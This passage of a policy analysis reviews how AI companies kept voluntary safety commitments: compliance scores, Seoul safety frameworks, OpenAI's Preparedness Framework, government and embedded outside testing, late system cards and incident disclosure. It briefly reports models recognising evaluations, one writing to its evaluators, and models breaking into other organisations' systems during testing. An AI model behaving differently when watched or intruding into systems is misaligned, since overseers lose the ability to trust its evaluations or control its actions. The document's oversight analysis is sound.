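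Relying on companies' own statements raises the scores. If a company wrote that experts had tested its model, the researchers did not check how long the experts had or whether the company acted on what they found. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, in a single week. OpenAI still received full marks for red teaming because the researchers looked at what it had published about o1. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), an index of how much say the public has over AI, also uses only public evidence, but it tries to limit this problem by separating written policies from working processes and giving more credit for an independent audit than for a company's own assurance.

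Companies also lost no points for acting against a commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two organisations that combat child sexual abuse material, although the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child exploitation. For consistency, they credited constructive steps regardless of what else a company did, but they acknowledge that this rule leaves them unsure whether a promise this general means anything.

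Promises that do not fit a company can raise or lower its score. The watermarking points raised the scores of companies with nothing to watermark, while a firm that mostly builds products on other companies' models may lose points because it has few weights to protect. The study may also have penalized companies over models that their commitments did not cover. The July 2023 text used the industry frontier to define which models were covered, but for the September signatories the White House used the company's own best model instead. The study scored every company on a flagship model. Microsoft's was Phi-4, a small model well behind the frontier, and Microsoft lost a point because its report on Phi-4 contained no tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Microsoft had signed the July text, which may not have required it to publish a report on Phi-4.

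Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off, which probably lowered its score. Without Apple, the overall average would be 55%. Lack of time may explain why Apple had not published a programme against insider threats, which takes a long time to build, but not why it had not published a list of a model's intended uses, which takes a few days.

A score is likely to be too low where a promise concerns confidential work, and too high where a company can earn the point with a partnership or an announcement. Nobody can calculate the net effect of these errors. The scores also can't show whether a promise changed anything. The search covered conduct from the start of 2023, so a company could earn points for practices it had before it signed.

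Assessments of the companies depended heavily on the standard used. Transformer reported in 2024 that Stein-Perlman thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often in a weak form. He said that even a bug bounty that excludes many problems with models "arguably complies". His verdict sounds kinder than the average score of 52% that Wang and colleagues gave, but it described much the same conduct. He asked whether a company had broken the words of the promise, while they asked whether it had published evidence of meeting a fairly demanding reading of it. Transformer and the study often agreed about practices they both examined. For example, Transformer reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, and the study withheld a point from each for the same reason. Meta told Transformer that it did test for autonomous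 cyber capabilities, which could be a step towards self-copying.

### No new scores since 2024

Nobody appears to have rescored the companies on the 2023 commitments using later evidence. Wang and colleagues released their study in August 2025, revised it that September and published it at an AI ethics conference in October, but every version uses the same cut-off, so the scores rest on evidence that is almost two years old. The companies have since replaced the models that the researchers examined, and a company's score today could be much higher or lower.

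The main alternative to reading public documents is to ask the companies. The journalist Melissa Heikkilä did this for MIT Technology Review in 2024, and six of the seven original signatories replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of progress on red teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on information sharing, reporting of flaws by outsiders and public reports. Asking can reveal work that a company never published, but it depends on the company's cooperation and yields only its own account. Emails published by the Brennan Center (2025), an American law and policy institute, include a December 2024 request to Amazon for a statement on its voluntary AI commitments. Amazon's communications staff replied that they were still waiting for information and needed more time.

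Wang and colleagues propose that companies report on each promise six months after making it, and that governments write promises precisely enough to show what evidence would be sufficient. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments beside the actions it has taken on each. If every signatory kept such a page, researchers would no longer have to guess whether a company that reported nothing had done nothing, and could repeat the scoring in weeks. Someone outside the company would still need to check that the page was true. Wang and colleagues rejected some of the companies' claims to have kept their promises. Meta, for example, counted its public documents about its models as information sharing, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing information that was not already public.

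## The safety frameworks promised at Seoul

By March 2025, a month after the deadline set at Seoul, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a safety framework, and no others had done so by that December. It is harder to tell whether the frameworks commit companies to anything, because most leave final decisions to the companies' executives.

### Who published, and when

In March 2025, METR listed frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Meta published its framework on 3 February, only a week before the summit. xAI had only a draft and did not release a final version until August.

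Six signatories had no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing AI governance practices, without a plan for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices.

METR's December 2025 list has the same twelve companies with frameworks and the same six without. The most recent check on any of the six comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine leading developers. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had not published a framework by early June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline.

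The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracked the 16 original signatories, applied a stricter test. It checked whether each company had fulfilled every component of the commitment by 10 February 2025, which it took as the deadline. Ten had not. Six of the original 16 had no full framework on METR's list, counting IBM and Samsung, so the other four, including Meta and xAI, must have published one that the group considered incomplete. The highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic, and six companies received an F. The group also found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including those that had published early.

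Mistral has defended its approach to safety, but not specifically its lack of a published framework. It told Axios that the Future of Life Institute's index penalizes developers of open models (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). It argued that customers can download its models and build in the safety controls they need. But Meta had also released open models, and it published a framework. The case for a framework is arguably stronger for open models, because a company can't take them back after release. Mistral may have an unpublished framework, because it signed the EU's code of practice, under which developers of the riskiest models supply one to the EU's AI Office, but that would not fulfil a promise to publish.

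### Comparable promises in China

DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, never signed the Seoul commitments. They and Z.ai signed a Chinese counterpart, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, published these in 2024. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites the academy's count of 17 signatories and reports finding no published framework from any of them.

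Some of the Chinese promises resemble those made at Seoul. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies are to define "realistic safety risk baselines", run regular security tests that simulate attacks, and assess how people could abuse AI in frontier fields. Other promises concern ordinary reliability, such as how well a model performs in healthcare, finance and law. A baseline could work like a threshold, but without a published framework, outsiders cannot tell where a company has set it.

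Comparing twelve published frameworks with none is unfair to the Chinese companies in one respect. They also answer to binding national rules, so the lack of a published framework is weaker evidence of how they manage risk. The institute's reviewers took those rules into account and gave Z.ai and Alibaba a D- on safety frameworks, though neither has published one. xAI, which has published one, got a D.

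### What the twelve frameworks contain

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which of nine elements each of twelve companies included in its safety framework as of December 2025. All twelve frameworks covered safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a way to update the framework. The other six elements were less common.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Missing from |
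|---|---|---|
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

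The strictest Seoul promise calls for thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment. Only six companies had all of these: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They are half of the companies that published frameworks and fewer than a third of those that signed. Anthropic has since removed its promise to pause unilaterally.

Even this count is generous, because it includes very weak versions of an element. xAI, for example, counts as having thresholds, but its framework describes them as something the company "may utilize".

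### From a named risk to a halt: OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is one of the more detailed frameworks, and its April 2025 version was still in force in June 2026. The way it handles the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon shows how its parts work together and where OpenAI keeps discretion.

OpenAI first chooses which risks to track, and it has chosen three: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A tracked risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. A risk is severe if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models, which describe how a model could lead to such harm. OpenAI consults outside experts at this stage but chooses the risks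 itself. Stelling and colleagues note that the company does not explain why the risks it left out fail its criteria.

Staff then test the model and try to draw out the most it can do, because a model that gives poor answers to a casual user may do much better for a determined attacker. OpenAI describes these methods unusually thoroughly, but it selects the tests and decides whether outsiders repeat them. The results go to the advisory group in a document called the Capabilities Report.

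The group compares the results with two thresholds. A model reaches *High* if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches *Critical* if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help.

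A lot depends on the word "meaningful", for which OpenAI's framework gives no figure. If novices complete a laboratory procedure 30% of the time with the model and 20% without it, one reviewer might consider the difference meaningful and another might not. The framework does give a figure for one of its self-improvement thresholds, which is progress at five times the 2024 rate, sustained for several months.

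OpenAI can still release a model that reaches High if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The safeguards are meant to make the model resist prompts designed to bypass its restrictions, let staff detect harmful use, and limit the riskiest capabilities to vetted users. The framework lists possible measures but doesn't commit OpenAI to any of them, and it sets no limit on how often attacks may succeed. OpenAI has outsiders test the safeguards if it deems this necessary and "high quality third-party testing is available". It may also look at what competitors do when judging whether its safeguards are adequate.

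The advisory group then makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's leaders make the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. Leaders can also decide without the group. A board committee can reverse the decision, which is a stronger check than most companies describe, although the committee doesn't have to approve each release in advance. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the advisory group. An executive could reasonably reply that someone has to make the final decision and that advisers aren't responsible for the company.

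OpenAI promises to halt further development if a model reaches Critical. This is the firmest commitment in the framework, but it takes effect only after the company concludes that its own model has crossed a threshold partly defined by words such as "highly dangerous". The promise does not cover withdrawing a model that people already use. OpenAI also does not promise to alert anyone outside the company when a model reaches Critical. It told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any external body, so the public might not find out if OpenAI reached the threshold and carried on.

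### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and her co-authors work at SaferAI, a French nonprofit that studies risk management. They scored the twelve frameworks, as they stood in October 2025, against 65 criteria in four equally weighted dimensions. Risk identification covers which dangers a company looks for. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it accepts and which measurements would show that the risk had exceeded that level. Risk treatment covers safeguards, and risk governance covers who decides and who checks.

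A company scores 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on each criterion, and the more important criteria carry more weight. Zero means the company doesn't mention the subject. Writing "we will" earns a higher score than writing "we may consider". One criterion, for example, is whether a company describes the most risk it would accept. Meta got 75% because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage through automated fraud. Google DeepMind got 10% because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either part of the phrase.

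| Dimension | Lowest | Median | Highest | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 7% | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 5% | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 5% | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 7% | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 8% | 18% | 34% | 54% |

Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and Nvidia 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it adopted the best provision any of the twelve has published on each criterion. These figures come from the revised study. In the December 2025 version, the top score was 35% and the ceiling was 52%.

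Stelling and colleagues call risk analysis and evaluation the weakest dimension. It has the lowest ceiling and the lowest top score of the four dimensions, but its median is a point higher than risk identification's, so a typical company is about equally weak in both. No company states what probability of severe harm it would accept. None sets a numerical target for its safeguards, such as blocking 99% of attacks, and none has a real process for finding kinds of risk that aren't already on its list.

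All twelve companies also scored zero on letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference, because none promised to do so. This matters for the Accord signed a year later, which doesn't include that promise either.

At SaferAI, one researcher scored each dimension first and two others reviewed the results for consistency, whereas the study of the White House commitments had two people score every item independently. A reviewer who sees a score of 25% is less likely to propose 50% than someone who hasn't seen a score, so SaferAI's method probably hides some disagreement. But the researchers published their reasons for every score, in more than 100,000 words, and anyone can contest them.

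The study discloses that SaferAI also helped G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework. G42 finished third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Its framework has the best score on several governance criteria, including 90% for a management committee on risk and 90% for annual outside audits. The governance ceiling of 75% therefore depends partly on a document that SaferAI helped draft.

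### What a low score means in a young field

The researchers took their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop it. An engineer can estimate how often a valve will fail because thousands of similar valves have been in service for years. Nobody has comparable data on AI models helping people make weapons, so a company that stated the probability of this might only be inventing a number. It therefore seems harsh to mark companies down for omitting that probability.

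Stelling and colleagues accept much of this. They describe their criteria as an aspirational benchmark and say that low scores reflect how new the field is. They chose this benchmark because regulators and investors may expect these frameworks to offer the same kind of assurance as risk management elsewhere. An earlier version of the paper gave another reason. Aviation and nuclear power improved step by step after accidents, but an AI disaster could be too large or too permanent to learn from in that way. If so, the AI industry can't take decades to improve, as aviation did. This is a good argument for starting early, but the methods are still missing.

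The peer ceiling helps to separate the two explanations. A typical company could go from 18% to 54% by adopting provisions that its competitors have already published, so the youth of the field is a poor excuse for that part of the shortfall. The remaining 46 points may require methods that nobody has developed yet. The gap between the median and the ceiling is largest in governance, at 55 percentage points, and a company needs no scientific advance to appoint a risk officer or set up an internal audit. The gap is smallest in risk analysis, at 22 points, but even the ceiling there is only 39%, so companies can fairly say that the science isn't ready.

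However, this ceiling is probably somewhat too high. Taking the best of twelve scores on each of 65 criteria also picks out the scorers' most generous judgements. On 16 criteria, the best score belongs to a company other than Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI or xAI. A company whose models are far from dangerous can easily promise a great deal, because it may never have to act on the promise. Even if the true ceiling were 45%, a typical company would have plenty of room to improve.

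A score of 34% also sounds worse than it is to readers who think of school marks. The Future of Life Institute had a panel of outside experts grade companies' safety frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and much of its evidence. The panel gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. It was hardly lenient. Axios notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. The panel graded newer texts, since METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic alone has issued five versions since the one SaferAI scored. Revisions may explain some of the difference, but most of it probably comes from the scale. The SaferAI percentages are more useful for comparing companies and finding gaps than for deciding whether a company has passed.

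In an earlier round of SaferAI's ratings, released in July 2025, Meta overtook Google DeepMind. DeepMind responded that the report didn't take all of its safety efforts into account, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). DeepMind is right, because SaferAI deliberately ignores research papers and system cards. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard with a wider scope, put DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%. SaferAI's ranking is therefore not a reliable guide to which company does more for safety.

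The reply does not address the criticism of the framework itself, since the public can't learn from a research paper on another subject what Google will do when a model reaches a threshold. Stelling and colleagues suggest that a framework can serve as a working document that helps a company learn, which may need vague wording and frequent changes, or as a promise to outsiders, which needs conditions they can check. They conclude that the present texts are better suited to helping companies learn.

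Even a precise framework would not guarantee that a company follows it. xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its evaluations, but in July 2025 it released its Grok 4 model without a system card.

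## What companies test and disclose, and how much the promises caused

Frontier developers test and disclose more than they did in early 2023, but several of these practices began before any government asked for a promise. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 and let outsiders probe the model four months before the White House commitments. The promises had their clearest effect on companies that started later and on the publication of safety frameworks, the one task that came with a deadline.

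### Tests inside the company

Before a developer releases a model, its own staff test whether the model could help with weapons or cyberattacks and whether its safeguards hold. The companies promised such tests in 2023. In 2024, Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer that outsiders knew neither the results of companies' red teaming nor exactly what the companies were testing for. The largest American developers now report results in most of their system cards, which partly addresses his complaint.

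*Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Ee and O'Brien, pointed out soon after the 2023 announcement that the companies had not explained how test results would affect the decision to release a model. They also had not promised that outside experts would see the final version, which might differ from an earlier one because of further training. Safety frameworks have since linked test results to release decisions, at least on paper, but companies still choose which version outsiders test.

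Test results are harder to trust for newer models, because these models often recognise when they are being tested. In October 2026, the evaluator Apollo Research found that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved much less often than its predecessors. But the model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and once wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought", so Apollo was less confident in the improvement. Argon also scored close to the maximum on Apollo's tests of its ability to sabotage AI research, so those tests can no longer measure how capable it is.

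OpenAI made a similar admission about its own tests six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), when it added that an absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. It also clarified which tests it had built after training. The voluntary commitments set no standard for how good a test must be.

### Access for government testers

The White House commitments of 2023 did not oblige companies to give any government access to unreleased models. Leading developers backed such access in November 2023 at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England. Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind was the only major developer to have given Britain's testing institute anything close to access before release.

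Access became more regular after companies signed individual agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic each signed one with the US institute in August 2024. The American and British institutes then tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published reports on both models by the end of the year. In July 2025 the US centre got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The centre later attacked the released version and found new vulnerabilities, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's own account. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

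This is a good example of what government testing can achieve, although the centre attacked the product when customers were already using it.

In May 2026 the US centre reached new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. That brought the total to five companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Tech Jack Solutions' *Trump Signs AI Cybersecurity Executive Order*, the centre's director, Chris Fall, has put the number of completed pre-release evaluations at more than 40. That briefing gives the wrong date for the order it describes, so its figure may also be wrong. If it is roughly right, the public has seen results from only a small share of the tests and cannot tell whether any of them delayed a release.

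The centre's independence is also in question. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it remains a division of the Commerce Department. In November 2026, the Associated Press said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). Testers who answer to political staff may find it harder to raise problems with a model that the president wants on the market.

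### The June 2026 order

Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026. The text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, places no duty on developers. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model"
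- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking might therefore fall outside the framework. The order also states that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

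Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to its trusted partners, although press reports usually describe them as a review before public release. If the partners then have the model for another month, the government could receive it two months before the public does.

The White House went through the finished framework with companies on 4 August but has not published it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the review, the model is to stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees' access is to be limited. The limit on employees' access goes further than most voluntary commitments, which concern release and include little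 about a company's own use of a model before then. But staff may already have been using a model for months by the time it is reviewed because, as Nolan reported, officials asked for models as close to launch as possible.

It is hard to establish who has complied. The AI Now Institute names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants, and Nolan reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. But agreeing to a process is a much smaller step than handing over a model, and there is no public list of models that companies have submitted. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were participating.

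The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But in November the White House declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The secrecy may also reduce participation. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported industry worries that companies left out of the briefing would not opt in because they knew too little about the framework.

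There is a case for keeping some details of testing secret, because publishing a test of hacking ability would help developers train models to do well on it and might show attackers what to look for. But these risks do not justify withholding the names of participating companies or the number of models reviewed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith".

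The best-documented cases of cooperation came before the framework existed, and one of them was not voluntary. In June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers approved by the administration, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press report published by AsiaOne. The same day, Anthropic said it could again offer Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes the administration as dictating, by mid-July, which companies could use new models from both developers.

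OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term model. Fear of Anthropic's fate cannot fully explain his cooperation, because a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models (Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026)). Still, every developer had now seen what happened to Anthropic. The law firm Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* notes that companies can choose when and how to engage with the review, but that one that declines may face criticism if its model later harms national security. After June, companies also had to consider that the Commerce Department might intervene.

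### Outside evaluators

The 2023 commitments included red teaming by independent experts, and the 2026 Accord calls for an outside auditor or evaluator. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it arranged outside assessments in areas including deception, planning of laboratory work and offensive hacking. Some outside testing is now normal among the largest American developers.

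Limited time and access have been the usual weaknesses of outside testing. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, METR said it had been given less time to test them than earlier models, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. METR suspected that more effort would have brought out higher performance, so its results were closer to a lower limit on what the models could do. OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

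Evaluators have since gained access to more than finished models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version of an Anthropic risk report, a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. This evidence helped METR check Anthropic's reasoning, but much of it was what Anthropic had chosen to write down. Then, in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* used this access to examine the risk from AI agents working inside the companies, a risk that tests timed to a public release can miss.

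Anthropic went further on 15 October 2026, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero stressed in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the company cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to redact sensitive information.

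That exception mattered a lot in METR's first report under the arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

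That is a legitimate reason, and METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they cannot check the estimate, and METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

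Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consultancy Accenture. Both have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish. Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators that hold equity in the company. By a broader standard, Accenture is less clearly independent, because it has had a partnership since 2025 to sell services based on Anthropic's models. Accenture is far too large to depend on that income, but it still has some reason to avoid embarrassing Anthropic.

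In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each can publish independently, but only about work within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Using four assessors with different skills reduces the risk that the result depends on one group's blind spot. The agreed scopes are the main weakness, since a problem that falls outside all four may go unexamined.

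Neither arrangement lets the assessors stop a release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other measures, such as measurement standards and a duty to fix the faults that testers find. METR's Chris Painter made much the same point to Transformer in 2024, calling for "external assessments with teeth". Embedded staff see far more than the evaluators of 2024 did, but they still depend on the company to act on their findings and to keep inviting them.

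### Late and missing system cards

Under the White House commitments, companies agreed to publish a report on every significant new model within scope, but with no deadline. Most large American developers now publish a system card when they release a major model, though several releases in 2024 and 2025 came without one.

| Model | Public release | First system card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days |
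| Deep Research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None | |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |

Google's delay was the shortest but drew the most organised complaint. It had labelled the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, although the public could use it. The first model card was only six pages long, and Google added more about its safety tests later in April. In August 2025, the campaign group PauseAI UK organised an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable and to name the outside bodies that tested each model. Google replied that it was keeping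 its commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks.

The parliamentarians could argue more convincingly from the purpose of the Seoul commitments than from their wording, which sets no date for reports on individual models. The White House promise applies more clearly. Gemini 2.5 Pro led several prominent rankings when it came out, so the promise covered it even if each new model raises the industry frontier. But that promise sets no date either, and Google could say that it published the report, though late. A model card that arrives three weeks after release is still much less useful, because by then people have already decided whether to rely on the model.

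OpenAI gave a different reason for publishing no card with GPT-4.1, saying that the model was not at the frontier. The White House text allows that reading, so a company can decide that a model used by millions of people needs no report. xAI had not signed the White House commitments, so its late card for Grok 4 went against only its own draft framework.

Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to publish much of this information, so a card published on time may reflect the law as much as the promise.

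### Incident reports

The companies promised less about incidents than about any other step. In 2023 they agreed to share information with governments and each other about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, but they did not agree to tell the public when one of their models caused harm.

The largest developers have begun to disclose safety incidents. By August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that a model had broken into another organisation's systems during testing. But they follow no common format or timetable. According to Nolan, OpenAI's researchers traced the origins of their case to early May and gave a detailed account at a security conference in August. Many details of Meta's case, by contrast, came from a news report. Because each company decides what to disclose, a company with more published incidents may simply be more open.

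### Two indexes that point in different directions

The AI Safety Index suggests modest improvement. Between the December 2024 and December 2025 editions, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers raised OpenAI's overall grade from D+ to C+, Google DeepMind's from D+ to C and Anthropic's from C to C+. Meta rose from F to D- and xAI from D- to D. The questions and some of the reviewers changed between editions, so a rise of one step means little. The gap between the leading three companies and the others is more reliable, and it remained in the 2026 edition's grades for safety frameworks. In December 2025, no company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than humans.

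The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities produce, gives a less favourable picture. It scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, from training data to how their models affect users. Wan, Klyman and colleagues published the third edition in December 2025. The table shows the five companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 and appeared in all three editions.

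| Company | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of these five | 38 | 50 | 38 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The researchers made the indicators more demanding for the third edition, which explains some of the fall after May 2024, but probably not all of it. Meta lost almost half its score, and it published no technical report for its Llama 4 models.

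The indexes are compatible because they measure different things. Broadly, companies have published more about their tests for dangerous capabilities while disclosing less about their data and computing power, which competitors would like to know about. The voluntary commitments covered information about capabilities, limits and safety tests, and hardly mentioned training data. This pattern is what one would expect if the promises had worked, but also if companies disclosed whatever did their business the least harm.

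### What the promises caused

A company that promises to test its models and then tests them may have planned to do so anyway. Good evidence that a promise changed a practice would show that the practice started or improved after the promise, that companies that made no such promise changed less, and that nothing else explains the difference. Only a few practices come close to meeting all three conditions.

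Some testing and disclosure practices predate the White House commitments. Google researchers proposed model cards in 2018. OpenAI and Anthropic had both already let the group that became METR test their models, and OpenAI had started paying outsiders who found security flaws. Ee and O'Brien note that four companies launched the Frontier Model Forum five days after the commitments were announced. That is too little time to set up an industry body, so its founders must have planned it beforehand, perhaps while they negotiated the commitments. White House pressure could have contributed, since Vice President Kamala Harris had met leading AI executives in May 2023, but it cannot explain what the companies were already doing in March.

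Three companies published safety frameworks before the Seoul commitments: Anthropic in September 2023, OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024, four days beforehand. The other nine companies with frameworks published theirs after Seoul. Six of them (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI) did so in February 2025, the month of the Seoul deadline, though xAI's was a draft. Commercial interest does not explain why six companies in three countries published frameworks in the same month. The expectation of new law explains the timing better, because European officials planned to ask for similar policies in a code they were drafting, but no legal deadline fell in that month.

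Careful companies may be more willing to sign, so signatories could look better even if signing changed nothing. Comparing average scores in the Transparency Index does little to settle whether signing matters. In December 2025, the six companies in the index that had signed the White House commitments averaged 48 points, and the seven others averaged 35. Most of that gap comes from IBM, which scored 95. Without IBM, the signatories average 38, and two companies that never signed, Writer and AI21 Labs, scored 72 and 66. AI21 also rose from 25 to 75 between the first two editions, more than any of the five signatories in the table. Writer and AI21 both sell mainly to businesses, which want to know what they are buying.

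The same problem affects the gap between the July and September 2023 signatories in the White House compliance scores.

Selection is a weaker explanation for the Seoul frameworks. xAI and Meta get low grades from most independent assessors, and xAI had no record of publishing safety policies, yet both produced a document by the deadline. xAI's was an incomplete draft, and a company that would have written a framework anyway would probably have taken the time to finish it. But six signatories published nothing, so the promise was not enough on its own. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which did not sign at Seoul, published no framework either.

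**Commercial motives.** A developer has good reason to protect its model weights whether or not it has promised to, because they are, as Ee and O'Brien note, the core intellectual property behind an AI system. System cards also help to sell models to banks and hospitals, whose risk managers ask for documentation. The effect of a promise should be easiest to see where keeping it costs the company money or embarrasses it. Companies' low scores for disclosing information that competitors could use, and their late system cards for products they were in a hurry to launch, suggest that they often put business first when it conflicted with their promises.

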